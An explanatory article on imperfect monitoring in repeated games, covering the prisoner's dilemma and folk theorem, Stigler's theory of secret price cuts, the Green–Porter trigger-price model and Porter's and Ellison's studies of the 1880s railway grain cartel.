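# Imperfect monitoring in repeated games and the collapse of cooperative restraint

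## Repeated games, restraint and what players can see

A repeated game is a model in game theory in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly, and each can base the next choice on what happened before. Economists use such models to explain restraint that no court or contract enforces, such as when rival firms keep prices high, towns around a lake limit what they pour into it, or states keep to a treaty. A participant could always gain immediately by breaking the arrangement, but holds back because the others would respond later. This explanation works only if the others find out. Under imperfect monitoring, players learn of one another's conduct unreliably, through prices, rumours or test results, and game theorists study how much restraint survives. Most applications concern cartels and traders, but the same reasoning is also relevant to a newer kind of norm, one against letting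 AI systems make decisions reserved for people.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The stage game, the single interaction that the players repeat, is usually a prisoner's dilemma. Two players simultaneously choose whether to keep to the agreed restraint or defect, breaking it for private gain. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory experiments, put all such games on one scale by setting the payoff of mutual restraint at 1 and that of mutual defection at 0. Two numbers then describe the game. The gain from defecting, g, is what a player earns above 1 by defecting while the other keeps to the restraint. The loss, ℓ, is how far below 0 the exploited player's payoff falls.

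| Payoff to the player who chooses the row | The other restrains | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 1 | −ℓ |
| Defect | 1 + g | 0 |

Both g and ℓ are positive, and g is smaller than 1 + ℓ. If g exceeded 1 + ℓ, the pair could earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by both holding back.

Suppose two bakers have agreed on a price for bread, with g and ℓ both at 0.5. Each earns 1 a week at the agreed price. If one undercuts the other, the undercutter earns 1.5 and the rival earns −0.5. If both undercut, each earns 0. Undercutting therefore earns a baker 0.5 more whether the rival keeps the agreed price (1.5 instead of 1) or undercuts (0 instead of −0.5). If they play for only one week, both defect and earn 0, although both could have earned 1. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither baker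 can gain by deviating alone. Promising beforehand to keep the price up doesn't change this, since each baker would gain by breaking the promise.

Repetition also fails to sustain cooperation if everyone knows which round is the last. Neither player has any future cooperation to protect in that round, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give this as the classic case of a fixed horizon undoing cooperation. They also concede that anecdotes and experiments show people cooperating in long but finite games, contrary to this argument.

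An open-ended game has no known last round. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 now if it comes next round and 0.81 if it comes the round after. δ can represent either the players' patience or the probability that the relationship will last another round. Experimenters use the second interpretation. After each round, a random draw decides whether the game continues, and the subjects know the odds.

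### The condition for restraint

If each player sees everything the other does, the harshest response to a defection is a strategy called Grim, in which a player holds back until someone defects and then defects in every later period. A player facing an opponent who follows Grim can compare the stream of payoffs from continued restraint with the stream from defecting.

Restrain throughout: 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ)

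Defect now: (1 + g) + 0 + 0 + … = 1 + g

Restraint is worth at least as much when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which rearranges to

δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

For the two bakers, with g = 0.5, the threshold for δ is 0.5/1.5, or one third. If δ is 0.5, holding back is worth 2 and defecting 1.5, so the agreement holds. If δ is 0.25, holding back is worth only 1.33, so the agreement fails. No other scheme can sustain it, because no punishment is heavier than Grim's. The threshold rises with the temptation g, from one half at g = 1 to two thirds at g = 2 and 0.9 at g = 9. The condition can also be written as g ≤ δ/(1 − δ), where the left side is the extra profit from defecting this period and the right side is the present value of the future restraint a defector forfeits.

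A threat deters only if the other player would carry it out. Players would carry out the threat of permanent defection, because once both expect it, a player who holds back alone gets −ℓ instead of 0. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect when all its threats are credible in this sense. Mutual restraint backed by Grim is subgame perfect whenever δ is at or above the threshold.

### What the folk theorem leaves open

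The bakers' agreement is one case of a more general result called the folk theorem. Game theorists knew it in the 1950s, and it got its name because nobody could say who had found it first. If players are patient enough and see one another's actions, they can sustain as an equilibrium almost any outcome that gives each of them more than a certain minimum. This minimum is the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to, whatever that player does. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 0, since a player who always defects never earns less.

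Later authors mostly worked on making the threats credible. James Friedman showed in 1971 that the threat of a permanent return to the one-shot equilibrium can sustain any outcome that everyone prefers to that equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin extended this to outcomes barely above the minimum, for players who discount the future. Their punishments last for a limited time, and in games with more than two players (where the theorem needs a technical condition on the payoffs) the punishers are rewarded afterwards.

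"Almost any outcome" includes lopsided deals. Suppose one baker keeps the price up every week while the other undercuts every fourth week. With g and ℓ at 0.5, the first earns an average of 0.625 a week and the second 1.125. Both averages are above 0, so sufficiently patient bakers could sustain this deal. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, at every value of δ. The theorem therefore establishes that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but it gives no reason to think that players will choose it.

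Theorists have objected for decades that the theory of repeated games can typically rule out no behaviour at all, and that its predictions assume all players know the exact discount factor. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) repeat both objections in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*. Players also have to settle on the same equilibrium out of many, which Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis call the problem of the "missing choreographer". Wolitzky (2022) mentions this problem in his survey *Cooperation in Large Societies* and says he knows of no work on whether it gets harder in larger groups in repeated games.

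In experiments, meeting the condition for cooperation makes cooperation much more common but does not guarantee it. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the choices of 2,415 subjects from 15 papers, all playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas under perfect monitoring. By their seventh repeated game, subjects cooperated in the opening round 14% of the time when δ was below g/(1 + g) and 49% of the time when it was at or above that threshold.

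Much of the shortfall has to do with ℓ, which does not appear in the condition at all. The derivation took for granted that the opponent follows Grim. A real player has to wonder. Suppose a player thinks it equally likely that the other follows Grim and that the other always defects. Holding back then pays only if

δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

For the bakers, this raises the threshold from one third to one half. In one experimental game with g = 1 and ℓ = 8, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9; the actual δ was 0.75, and cooperation was very low. Dal Bó and Fréchette also used the pooled data to estimate how subjects would behave in a game with the bakers' payoffs. By the fifteenth repeated game, they estimate opening-round cooperation at about 20% when the continuation probability is 0.105, 50% when it is 0.5 and 81% when it is 0.895, so even meeting the stricter threshold does not guarantee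 that a majority cooperates. It is safest to treat g/(1 + g) as a floor, below which experienced players mostly abandon restraint.

### Perfect, public and private monitoring

All of this assumes perfect monitoring, meaning that every player sees every past action. For example, two petrol stations that face each other across a road and post their prices on tall signs can each see every price the other sets.

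Under imperfect public monitoring, all players see the same noisy signal of past actions instead of the actions themselves. Wolitzky mentions the level of pollution in a common water source. Suppose the towns around a lake all see the same pollution reading. A high reading may mean that one of them has dumped waste or only that a dry summer has left less water. The towns cannot tell which, but each knows the reading and knows that the others know it.

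Private monitoring removes this common knowledge because each player sees a different signal, hidden from the others. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori 2001) includes the exchange of goods of uncertain quality as one application. For example, a farmer might supply cheese to a carpenter in return for repairs. Each judges what they receive, but neither learns the other's judgment. If a good cheese spoils on the way, the carpenter may conclude that the farmer cheated and start doing shoddy work. The farmer, who does not know the cheese spoiled, then takes the shoddy work for the first offence.

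The towns can agree in advance that a reading above some level starts a punishment phase, a period of non-cooperation, and all of them will know when it has begun. The farmer and the carpenter have no shared signal to trigger one. Kandori attributes the mathematical difficulty of private monitoring to this lack of shared information.

### False alarms and the likelihood ratio

The simplest noisy signal is either good or bad. The false-alarm rate, p, is the probability of a bad signal when everyone complies. The detection rate, q, is the probability of a bad signal when one player defects. The likelihood ratio, L = q/p, is how many times as likely a bad signal is after a defection as after compliance.

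Cavounidis and colleagues use an example with two firms that watch a market price. The price is high with probability 0.9 when both restrict output and 0.8 when one defects. A low price is the bad signal, so p is 0.1, q is 0.2 and L is 2. The other rows of the table are invented for comparison.

| Signal | False-alarm rate p | Detection rate q | Likelihood ratio L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect monitoring | 0 | 1 | no upper limit |
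| Careful audit | 0.02 | 0.60 | 30 |
| Jumpy alarm | 0.45 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Market price | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The jumpy alarm detects nine defections in ten and the market price only two in ten, but they have the same likelihood ratio, L. Suppose a bad signal triggers a punishment of a given size. Defecting raises the chance of that punishment from p to q, so the deterrent is (q − p) times its size. Players who comply still suffer it with probability p. Deterrence per unit of undeserved punishment is therefore (q − p)/p, which equals L − 1. This is 29 for the careful audit, 1 for both the jumpy alarm and the market price, and 0 for the coin toss, where defecting does not raise the risk of punishment. Wolitzky (2024), in the MIT lecture *Topics in Repeated Games*, describes the likelihood ratio difference as the key measure of information for incentives. For a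 bad signal in this two-valued case, that difference is L − 1.

The detection rate still affects how severe the punishment has to be. Defecting raises the risk of a bad signal by 0.45 under the jumpy alarm and by 0.10 under the market price, so the alarm can deter the same temptation with a punishment less than a quarter as severe. But the alarm also triggers punishment in almost half of the periods in which nobody has defected. Any signal with p above 0 will sometimes do the same, and in a cartel the result is a price war set off by noise.

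### Detection, numbers and temptation

At a given level of patience, the amount of restraint a group can sustain depends on three quantities: the quality of detection (expressed by p, q and L), the number of players, and the gain from defecting.

Wolitzky points out that under perfect monitoring, when players punish by returning to the one-shot equilibrium, the discount factor they need to sustain cooperation does not depend on the number of players. Perfect monitoring therefore offers no obvious reason for large groups to find cooperation harder. But he considers it a strong assumption for a small group and an extreme one for a large group. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky likewise say that members of a small group can observe one another's behaviour accurately, whereas a large group has more limited information about the past. Group size hinders cooperation by limiting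 what players can see, so Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) study group size, monitoring precision and discounting together in *Repeated Games with Many Players*.

A larger gain from defecting, g, raises the patience that restraint requires, even under perfect monitoring. If g rises from 0.5 to 2, the required patience doubles from one third to two thirds. It is higher still when the signal is noisy, because a defector may escape notice.

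## Stigler on secret price cuts

Sellers who agree on a high price are in the same position as the two bakers, but they usually know less about what the others are doing. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, asked why such agreements hold in some industries and collapse in others. He assumed that sellers want to collude, since together they can earn as much as a monopolist. But any of them could gain by secretly undercutting the rest, so they have to police the agreement, and Stigler treated policing as a problem of information.

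### What sellers can find out

Sellers can remove the temptation to cut prices secretly by merging, by fixing each firm's share of the market and inspecting its output, or by assigning every buyer to one seller. A firm that cannot win extra customers gains little by cutting its price. But antitrust authorities can easily spot these arrangements, so Stigler concentrated on sellers who have agreed only on prices. Inspecting one another's accounts gives these sellers limited assurance that no one is cheating. Buyers know what they paid, but they have reasons to mislead. A buyer may invent a rival's offer to get a better one, or hide a real discount for fear of losing it.

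Discounts to many small buyers rarely stay secret. If a rival has an independent 1% chance of hearing about each discount, the probability that it hears about at least one of n discounts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 63% for 100 buyers and almost 100% for 1,000. Stigler therefore predicted that colluding sellers would charge small shops the agreed price while secretly giving discounts to large chains.

With large buyers, the main evidence of a price cut is that customers switch sellers. A cut helps the seller who makes it only if it attracts customers, which reduces rivals' sales. But customers also switch for reasons unrelated to price.

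### Telling cheating from bad luck

Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, explain the difficulty with an example of six sellers and 60 buyers. Suppose the sellers are flour mills and the buyers are bakeries that each need one load a week. All the mills charge the agreed price, so each bakery chooses one by rolling a die. A mill sells ten loads a week on average, with a standard deviation of 2.9. In about one week in five, it sells seven or fewer even though nobody has cheated.

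Now suppose one mill cuts its price slightly and wins one customer a week from each of the other five. It sells 15 loads a week instead of ten, so its gain from defecting, g, is close to 0.5. Each honest mill's average falls from ten to nine, too small a change to notice in any single week. But the standard deviation of a mill's average sales over T weeks is only 2.9/√T. An honest mill that waits until the missing load amounts to two standard deviations will wait about 33 weeks.

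This delay raises the patience that restraint requires. If the others take T weeks to notice and then abandon the agreement for good, the cutter earns 1 + g for T weeks and nothing afterwards. Restraint is worth at least as much when

δᵀ ≥ g/(1 + g).

With g = 0.5 and T = 1, this gives the bakers' threshold of one third. With T = 33, the weekly discount factor has to be at least 0.967.

Carlton and Peltzman conclude from the theory that, in general, collusion is harder the more a seller's sales normally vary. They list several market features that affect this variation. The table gives calculations for some of them for the mills.

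| Market | Average weekly sales per mill | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six mills, 60 bakeries | 10 | 2.9 | 29% |
| Four mills instead of six | 15 | 3.4 | 22% |
| Three of the six merge (figures for the merged mill) | 30 | 3.9 | 13% |
| 30 bakeries, each buying two loads | 10 | 4.1 | 41% |
| Each bakery has a 90% chance of returning to its usual mill | 10 | 1.4 | 14% |

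With loyal customers, a mill needs only about eight weeks to notice the missing load, and the required discount factor falls to 0.87.

### The point at which losses look suspicious

Buyer loyalty is central to Stigler's model, which represents it as the probability r that a buyer returns to its usual seller when nobody is cutting prices. Stigler asked how many customers a seller could lose, and to which rivals, before it would stop attributing the losses to chance.

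In the six-mill example with r = 0.9, each mill has ten regular customers and expects to lose one of them per round of purchases. The standard deviation of that loss is √(10 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 0.95. Under Stigler's rule, losses become suspicious at one standard deviation above the expected number, so the threshold here is 1.95 customers.

The mill then looks at where its lost customers went. If 1.95 customers scattered at random among five rivals, each rival would get 0.39 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.56. The mill suspects any rival that takes more than 0.95, the mean plus one standard deviation. An honest rival normally takes 0.2, so a price-cutter can take about 0.75 extra customers from this mill without arousing suspicion, which adds 7.5% to its own sales. If it takes as many from each of its five rivals, it can add 37%.

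The five rivals can lower this limit by comparing records. Their combined losses vary proportionally less than each mill's losses do, so by the same rule the cutter can then gain only 21%. However, the cutter may be one of the firms supplying the records.

Stigler tabulated these limits for many combinations of sellers and buyers. The table gives some of his results for r = 0.9. Its last column is the gain from one rival multiplied by the number of rivals.

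| Sellers | Undetected gain from one rival, 100 buyers in all | Undetected gain from one rival, 400 buyers in all | Gain from all rivals, 100 buyers in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 4% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 2.6% | 22% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 2.4% | 49% |
| 20 | 5.5% | 2.4% | 105% |

With four times as many buyers, the undetected gain falls by about half, because chance movements largely cancel out among many customers. Once there are several sellers, adding more barely changes what a price cutter can take from any one rival. But each additional rival is another source of customers, so the total temptation rises roughly in proportion to the number of rivals. If nine of ten sellers pool their records, the 49% in the last column falls to 28.5%.

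Cheating is also easier to hide when buyers are less loyal. With five sellers and 100 buyers, the undetected gain from one rival rises from 4.3% at r = 0.95 to 5.6% at 0.9, 7.4% at 0.8 and 8.7% at 0.7. This gives buyers a reason to switch suppliers even when all prices are equal, because switching makes it harder to detect a seller who might offer them a discount.

New buyers also make secret price cuts harder to detect, because they have no usual seller. With ten sellers, 100 old buyers and 10 new buyers a year, a price cutter can add up to 17% to its sales from new buyers alone without being detected, even if its rivals pool their records.

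### Sealed bids, large orders and concentration

Governments often buy through sealed bidding, in which sellers submit their prices in secret and the buyer opens all the bids in public. Every seller then learns who offered what, which amounts to perfect monitoring. Stigler considered this the ideal way to detect price cuts, unless a seller bribes the purchasing agent. He predicted that collusion would always work better against buyers who fully and truthfully report the offers they receive. Governments still do not always pay collusive prices, which he explained partly by noting that a government is usually too small a customer to repay the costs of colluding.

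A client who commissions an office building, by contrast, places one large order and may never return, so a builder who loses the job has not lost a regular customer. Unless the bids are public, the losing builders cannot tell whether the winner undercut them. Stigler expected little successful collusion where the important buyers keep changing. Carlton and Peltzman add that sales vary more when buyers place big orders in some weeks and none in others. A large order increases the gain from defecting, and irregular timing makes the defection harder to detect.

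The Herfindahl index, a measure of how concentrated an industry is, also comes out of the model. The index, H, is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. It is 1 for a monopoly and 1/6 for six equal mills. Suppose n new buyers arrive, and each chooses a firm with probability equal to that firm's market share, s. The number of new buyers a firm attracts has variance ns(1 − s), where variance is the square of the standard deviation. Since the shares add up to 1, the total over all firms is

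n Σ s(1 − s) = n(1 − H).

Random movement of customers therefore falls as H rises, which makes a price cut harder to hide. If three of the six mills merge, H rises from 0.17 to 0.33 and the total variance falls by a fifth. Stigler derived a similar but approximate expression for old customers who switch sellers.

Carlton and Peltzman point out that Stigler linked the Herfindahl index to the detection of secret price cuts without showing that prices depend on the index. Even so, the US Department of Justice adopted it in its 1982 merger guidelines. Carlton and Peltzman suspect the department did so because William Baxter, then head of its Antitrust Division, admired Stigler's economics.

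### How well the evidence supports the theory

Stigler first tested whether prices fall as the number of sellers rises. In 53 cities in 1939, newspaper advertising rates, adjusted for circulation, were about 10% higher where there was one evening paper than where there were two. The difference is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Among 345 AM radio stations in four Midwestern states in 1961, doubling the number of stations in a county was associated with rates about 5% lower, though this estimate was just as uncertain. He took these small effects as consistent with his model, in which buyers matter as much as the number of sellers. But he did not measure buyers' behavior in either study, and in his tables the total temptation to cheat rises steeply with the number of sellers.

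Stigler also compared concentration with profits in 17 industries from 1953 to 1957. The rank correlation between the Herfindahl index (H) and profitability was between 0.52 and 0.73, depending on how he measured profits. But he saw no relationship among industries with H below 0.25, and he conceded that the results would support any theory in which competition increases with the number of firms.

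The last test used the prices that buyers paid for eight steel products in 1939. The average discount from the list price ranged from 0.9% for cold-finished bars to 8.8% for cold-rolled strip. Discounts were larger for products whose prices varied more from sale to sale, which Stigler read as a sign that poor information encourages price-cutting. But giving discounts to only some buyers makes prices vary whether or not information is poor. He also wrote that discounts were larger in more concentrated product lines. His figures show the reverse, with a rank correlation of about −0.55, which fits his theory better. The survey also left out some of the largest buyers, for whom the theory predicts the largest discounts.

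Stigler did not consider his results strong support for his theory. Carlton and Peltzman agree. They explain that his tests mostly relate prices or profits to concentration, as earlier economists had done, and so do not test the new part of the theory, which concerns how easily sellers can detect cheating.

Experimenters later tested that part more directly. Davis and Holt (1998), in *Conspiracies and Secret Discounts in Laboratory Markets*, let sellers conspire. Almost all groups kept prices near the monopoly level when all prices were public, but prices tended to fall towards the competitive level when sellers could offer secret discounts. Feinberg and Snyder (2002), in *Collusion with secret price cuts*, had pairs of students set prices without seeing each other's choices, and occasionally wiped out both players' earnings to imitate a collapse in demand. Students who learned of each collapse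 afterwards chose the collusive price 68% of the time, compared with 21% for those who were never told. There were only 16 students, and those who were never told had cooperated less from the start. But their earnings also fell by a third from their earlier rounds with full information, while the other group's stayed the same.

The record of real cartels is less favourable to Stigler. Levenstein and Suslow's (2006) survey of empirical research, *What Determines Cartel Success?*, found that cheating occasionally breaks up cartels, but that new competitors and disputes over adjusting the agreement are bigger threats. Detection may still be important, because successful cartels spend money on it, for instance by reporting their sales to one another. Sellers who expect that they couldn't detect cheating may also never form a cartel. The evidence on large buyers is mixed. In one statistical test,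 export cartels with larger customers dissolved sooner, but the vitamin cartel sold to companies as large as Kellogg and Tyson Foods.

### What happens after suspicion

Stigler explained when a seller would infer cheating, but said little about what the seller would do next. He expected rivals to match a price cut once they knew of it, which would remove the cutter's advantage. But matching can be costly for the rivals, and he did not show why each would match the cut instead of leaving the punishment to others.

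Stigler also did not work out what happens when honest sellers come under suspicion, which his rule makes common. Suppose all six mills are honest and r is 0.9. A mill loses at least two of its ten regular customers in 26% of rounds, and any rival that gains one of them looks like a cheat. With all six mills making this check, at least one has grounds for suspicion in 84% of rounds. Stigler's estimate of about 10% is the probability that one seller suspects one particular rival. A stricter rule would cause fewer false alarms but would also let a real cheat take more customers.

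Each mill sees only its own sales, so it may respond to a price cut that never happened. The other mills may then mistake its response for the first offence, as with the farmer and the carpenter, and a price war may start. But if a suspicious mill never responds, the others can safely undercut it. Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) studies this dilemma in a model where all firms observe the same market price.

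## The Green–Porter model of punishment on a noisy price

In Green and Porter's model, the firms sell identical goods, and each decides only how much to produce. They all see the market price, but no firm sees what the others produce. The price depends on total output and on demand, which varies randomly in ways the firms cannot observe directly. A low price may mean that one firm has produced more than its share, or only that demand was weak. This is imperfect public monitoring, and because all the firms see the same price, they can agree in advance on how to respond to it.

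### The trigger price

The firms agree on a restricted total output, divide it among themselves and choose a trigger price. Each keeps to its share while the market price stays at or above the trigger. If the price falls below it, every firm switches to Cournot output, the amount that earns a firm the most given what the others produce. This is the equilibrium of the one-shot game, so it corresponds to mutual defection. Total output is higher than a monopolist's, and profits are lower. This price war lasts T − 1 periods, whatever happens to prices in the meantime, and the firms return to their restricted outputs T periods after the price first fell below the trigger.

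Suppose some salt producers expect an average price of $100 a tonne when all of them keep to their shares, and they set the trigger at $80. Random changes in demand make the price vary around its average in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of about 16% of that average. The price then falls below $80 in 10% of periods even if nobody overproduces, so the false-alarm rate p is 0.10. If one producer expands enough to lower the average price to $92, the price falls below $80 in 20% of periods, so the detection rate q is 0.20. If its extra output lowers the average only to $98, q is 0.12.

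Green and Porter describe four features of an industry that would fit their model. First, it is stable over time, so firms know what to expect. Second, firms compete only through output and cannot divide the market or differentiate their products. They therefore cannot single out a suspect, and any punishment hurts every firm, guilty or not. Third, all information except each firm's own output is public, so all firms know when a price war has begun. Fourth, the signal of firms' conduct is imperfect, so the model does not fit industries that award a few contracts by publicly opened sealed bids or those with accurate, current figures on market shares.

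### What false alarms cost

Let π be a firm's expected profit in a period of restraint, d its expected profit in a price war, and F the chance that the price falls below the trigger in a period of restraint. The firm's expected value at the start of such a period, V, satisfies

V = π + (1 − F)δV + F[(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ⁻¹)d + δᵀV].

The firm earns π now. With probability 1 − F, restraint continues next period. With probability F, the firm earns d for T − 1 periods and then returns to restraint. Solving for V gives

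V = (π − d)/(1 − δ + (δ − δᵀ)F) + d/(1 − δ).

The last term is the value of competing forever, and the first is what collusion adds.

For the salt producers, let π = 10, d = 6, δ = 0.95 and T = 10. Competing forever is worth 6/0.05 = 120, and colluding without any price wars would be worth 10/0.05 = 200, a gain of 80. With F = 0.10, V is about 167, so the gain is only 47. Noise therefore costs the producers 41% of the gain from colluding, although none of them has cheated. On average, they alternate between ten periods of restraint and nine of price war.

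Suppose one producer can earn 11 instead of 10 by overproducing whenever the others hold back. If overproducing raises F to 0.20, the producer's value falls to about 162, so it does better by holding back. If overproducing raises F only to 0.12, the producer's value rises to about 174, and the agreement fails.

A single act of overproduction gives the same answer. A price war reduces a firm's value by

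(δ − δᵀ)(V − d/(1 − δ)) = 0.351 × 47 ≈ 16.5.

Overproducing once earns a firm an extra 1, while a price war loses it 16.5. If the extra output raises the risk of a war by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 1.65, but if it raises the risk by 2 points, the expected loss is only 0.33. Deterrence requires a rise of about 6 points. Under perfect monitoring, the same temptation would be easy to deter. Restraint earns 4 more than competition, so if payoffs are rescaled to make restraint worth 1 and competition worth 0, the extra profit g is 0.25, and restraint needs a discount factor of only 0.2.

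The producers can strengthen the deterrent by lengthening the price war, but this also makes false alarms more expensive. The table keeps F at 0.10 under restraint and varies only the length.

| Length of price war | Value of the firm | Share of the gain from colluding lost to noise | Cost of setting off a war | Rise in F needed to deter an extra profit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 193 | 9% | 3.5 | 29 points |
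| 4 periods | 179 | 26% | 10.4 | 9.6 points |
| 9 periods | 167 | 41% | 16.5 | 6.1 points |
| Permanent | 148 | 66% | 26.2 | 3.8 points |

If overproduction raises F by 10 points, a price war of four periods is enough to deter it, and the producers do better than they would with a war of nine. If it raises F by only 2 points, even a permanent war won't deter it, and the producers would have to change the trigger price or restrict output less. Green and Porter considered only the simplest kind of scheme, but they note that firms could make the length of the war depend on how far the price has fallen. Later theorists looked for the best possible punishments.

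### Why price wars follow honest conduct

No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium. The firms know one another's costs and can work out that nobody gains by overproducing. When the price falls, they know weak demand is responsible, but they still start a price war.

The producers respond to a low price with a price war, even when they believe nobody cheated, because ignoring it would remove the reason for restraint. If the salt producers ignored every price below $80, each could earn 11 instead of 10 by overproducing, without risking a war. All of them would then overproduce, and low prices would be the result of cheating. In equilibrium, the profit from producing slightly more has to equal the added risk of a war multiplied by the profit lost in it. Once a war has begun, no firm gains by restricting its output alone.

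Each salt producer loses 16.5 when a war starts, so all of them would gain by agreeing to overlook the low price this once and call off the war. The equilibrium rules out only gains that a firm can make on its own. If the producers came to expect such agreements, the threat of a price war would no longer deter anyone.

In Green and Porter's model, price wars recur indefinitely in a stable cartel and help to keep it together, which also changes how economists should interpret them. Under the traditional view, a sharp fall in price followed later by a sharp rise, without any obvious change in costs or demand, meant either that a cartel had broken down and re-formed or that established firms were trying to drive out a newcomer. Some argued that antitrust authorities had little reason to intervene in such an industry, because they thought collusion was already failing.

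The Green–Porter model gives researchers a way to look for collusion in price data. Under perfect monitoring, an effective threat never has to be carried out, so a collusive industry may show only steady prices, and researchers may struggle to tell it from a competitive one. A cartel with a noisy signal alternates between cooperation and punishment, and researchers can try to identify these phases statistically.

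### More firms and noisier demand

The firms choose how far to restrict output, as well as the trigger price and the length of the price war. In *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, Porter (1981) found that when they choose all three optimally, they generally produce more than the output that would maximize their joint profit in a single period.

If the firms produce slightly more than the monopoly output, their joint profit in normal periods barely falls, because it is still near its peak. Each firm is then less tempted to overproduce, so the cartel can rely on rarer or shorter price wars and lose less profit to them.

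Porter also found that the best total output never falls as the number of firms grows, and that it approaches the Cournot level, so restraint disappears in a large industry. In the salt example, one of a few large producers might lower the average price from $100 to $92 by expanding, while one of many small producers might lower it by $2 at most. The price then reveals too little about any one firm's output for the threat of punishment to deter it from expanding. Extra sellers increase the temptation to cheat in Stigler's model, and here they also make the price a weaker signal of each firm's output.

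The cartel's best output stays the same or rises when demand becomes more variable. Larger chance movements make overproduction harder to detect from the price, so the cartel may have to tolerate more output even in normal periods. Noise can therefore hurt a cartel both by causing price wars and by reducing how much restraint the firms attempt between those wars.

### The railway cartel of the 1880s

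Green and Porter thought the American rail freight industry of the 1880s fitted their conditions well. Its Joint Executive Committee was a legal cartel of three to five railways that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast. In *A Study of Cartel Stability* (1983), Porter tested whether the committee's rates reflected switches between collusion and competition. Ellison later used the same records to investigate what started the price wars, in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (1994).

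In a 2022 lecture at MIT, Ellison described how the cartel monitored its members. The railways hired Albert Fink, a leading cartel consultant, who announced the official rate and had low-paid workers count the grain wagons leaving Chicago. The railways therefore knew how much grain each carried but not whether a rival had secretly given a shipper a discount. This is the reverse of the Green–Porter model, in which firms see the price but not one another's output. Green and Porter had noted that the same reasoning could apply to firms that monitor their market shares. A discount would show up as an unusually large share for one railway, or as unexpectedly heavy traffic overall.

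Porter had 328 weekly observations, from January 1880 to April 1886. A fall in the rate could reflect lower costs or weaker demand instead of a price war, so he estimated two equations together. The first related the quantity of grain shipped by rail to the rate and to whether the Great Lakes were open to ships, which carried grain more cheaply. The second related the rate to the quantity shipped, which affected costs, and to whether the railways were cooperating. Porter assumed that ice on the lakes affected demand for rail transport but did not otherwise affect how the railways set their rates. This let him distinguish changes in demand from changes in the railways' behaviour.

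Porter identified price wars in two ways. One relied on press reports from the time. The other, a switching regression, treated cooperation as unobserved and estimated which of two pricing patterns better explained each week's figures. Rates were about 46% higher in cooperative weeks than in price wars by the first method and about 72% higher by the second, which classified a little over a quarter of the weeks as price wars. He rejected the hypothesis that changes in costs and demand alone explained the data.

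The raw figures also show abrupt changes. Before the first price war, the official rate was mostly between 30 and 40 cents per hundred pounds. It then dropped from 35 to 16 cents in a week. Ellison finds it implausible that the cost of carrying grain had suddenly halved.

The second method fits the data much better than the first, with R² rising from 0.32 to 0.86, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the method uses the rates themselves to decide which weeks belong to a price war. Its count is, however, similar to one from another historical record. In *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013) used a report from 1893 to count 251 weeks in which the cartel kept to the recommended railway rate, compared with 246 cooperative weeks in Porter's estimates and 203 in the press reports.

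A cartel that kept collapsing and re-forming could also produce two levels of pricing, so finding them does not by itself confirm the Green–Porter theory. Ellison therefore asked whether price wars were continuous episodes and whether they followed signs of possible cheating. He changed Porter's method by allowing unusually high or low demand to persist from week to week and letting the chance of cooperation depend on whether the railways had cooperated the week before.

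His estimates imply that a cooperative week had about a 2.7% chance of being followed by a price war, and that a price war, once started, had about a 6.9% chance of ending each week. On average, cooperation would last about 38 weeks and a price war about 14, which is consistent with the long price wars the theory requires.

Ellison's changes also resolved a puzzle about demand. Porter had estimated its elasticity at −0.8, meaning that a 1% rise in the rate would reduce traffic by only 0.8%. The cartel could then have raised its rates, carried less grain and still taken in more money. Ellison's estimate was −1.8, at which a higher rate would have reduced revenue. If the railways priced at cost during wars, this estimate implies that their markup in cooperative periods was about 85% of a monopolist's.

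The evidence on what started the wars is weaker. A war was more likely after one railway had an unusually large market share or total demand was unexpectedly high, but these effects were only marginally significant and too small to deter cheating. According to Ellison, a railway that cheated could gain 10% in market share while raising the chance of a price war by only a few percentage points.

Fink may have been too slow to start price wars, in which case the railways had good reason to cheat. Ellison found some signs that they did, in periods when demand was suspiciously high. Or Fink may have used a better signal that Ellison's variables captured only imperfectly, which would make the estimated response look weaker than it was. The data contain only eight to eleven price wars, which is hardly enough to decide between these explanations. The recorded rates are also official ones, so they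 do not show secret discounts.

Mariuzzo and Walsh looked to the grain market for the cause of the cartel's unstable periods. They compared New York futures prices, which show what traders expected grain to cost, with the prices that followed. Unexpected changes in grain prices helped set off the unstable periods, while unusual market shares did not. This agrees with Green and Porter's claim that outside shocks can start price wars without any cheating, but it does not establish that the railways would have cheated if they had ignored those shocks.

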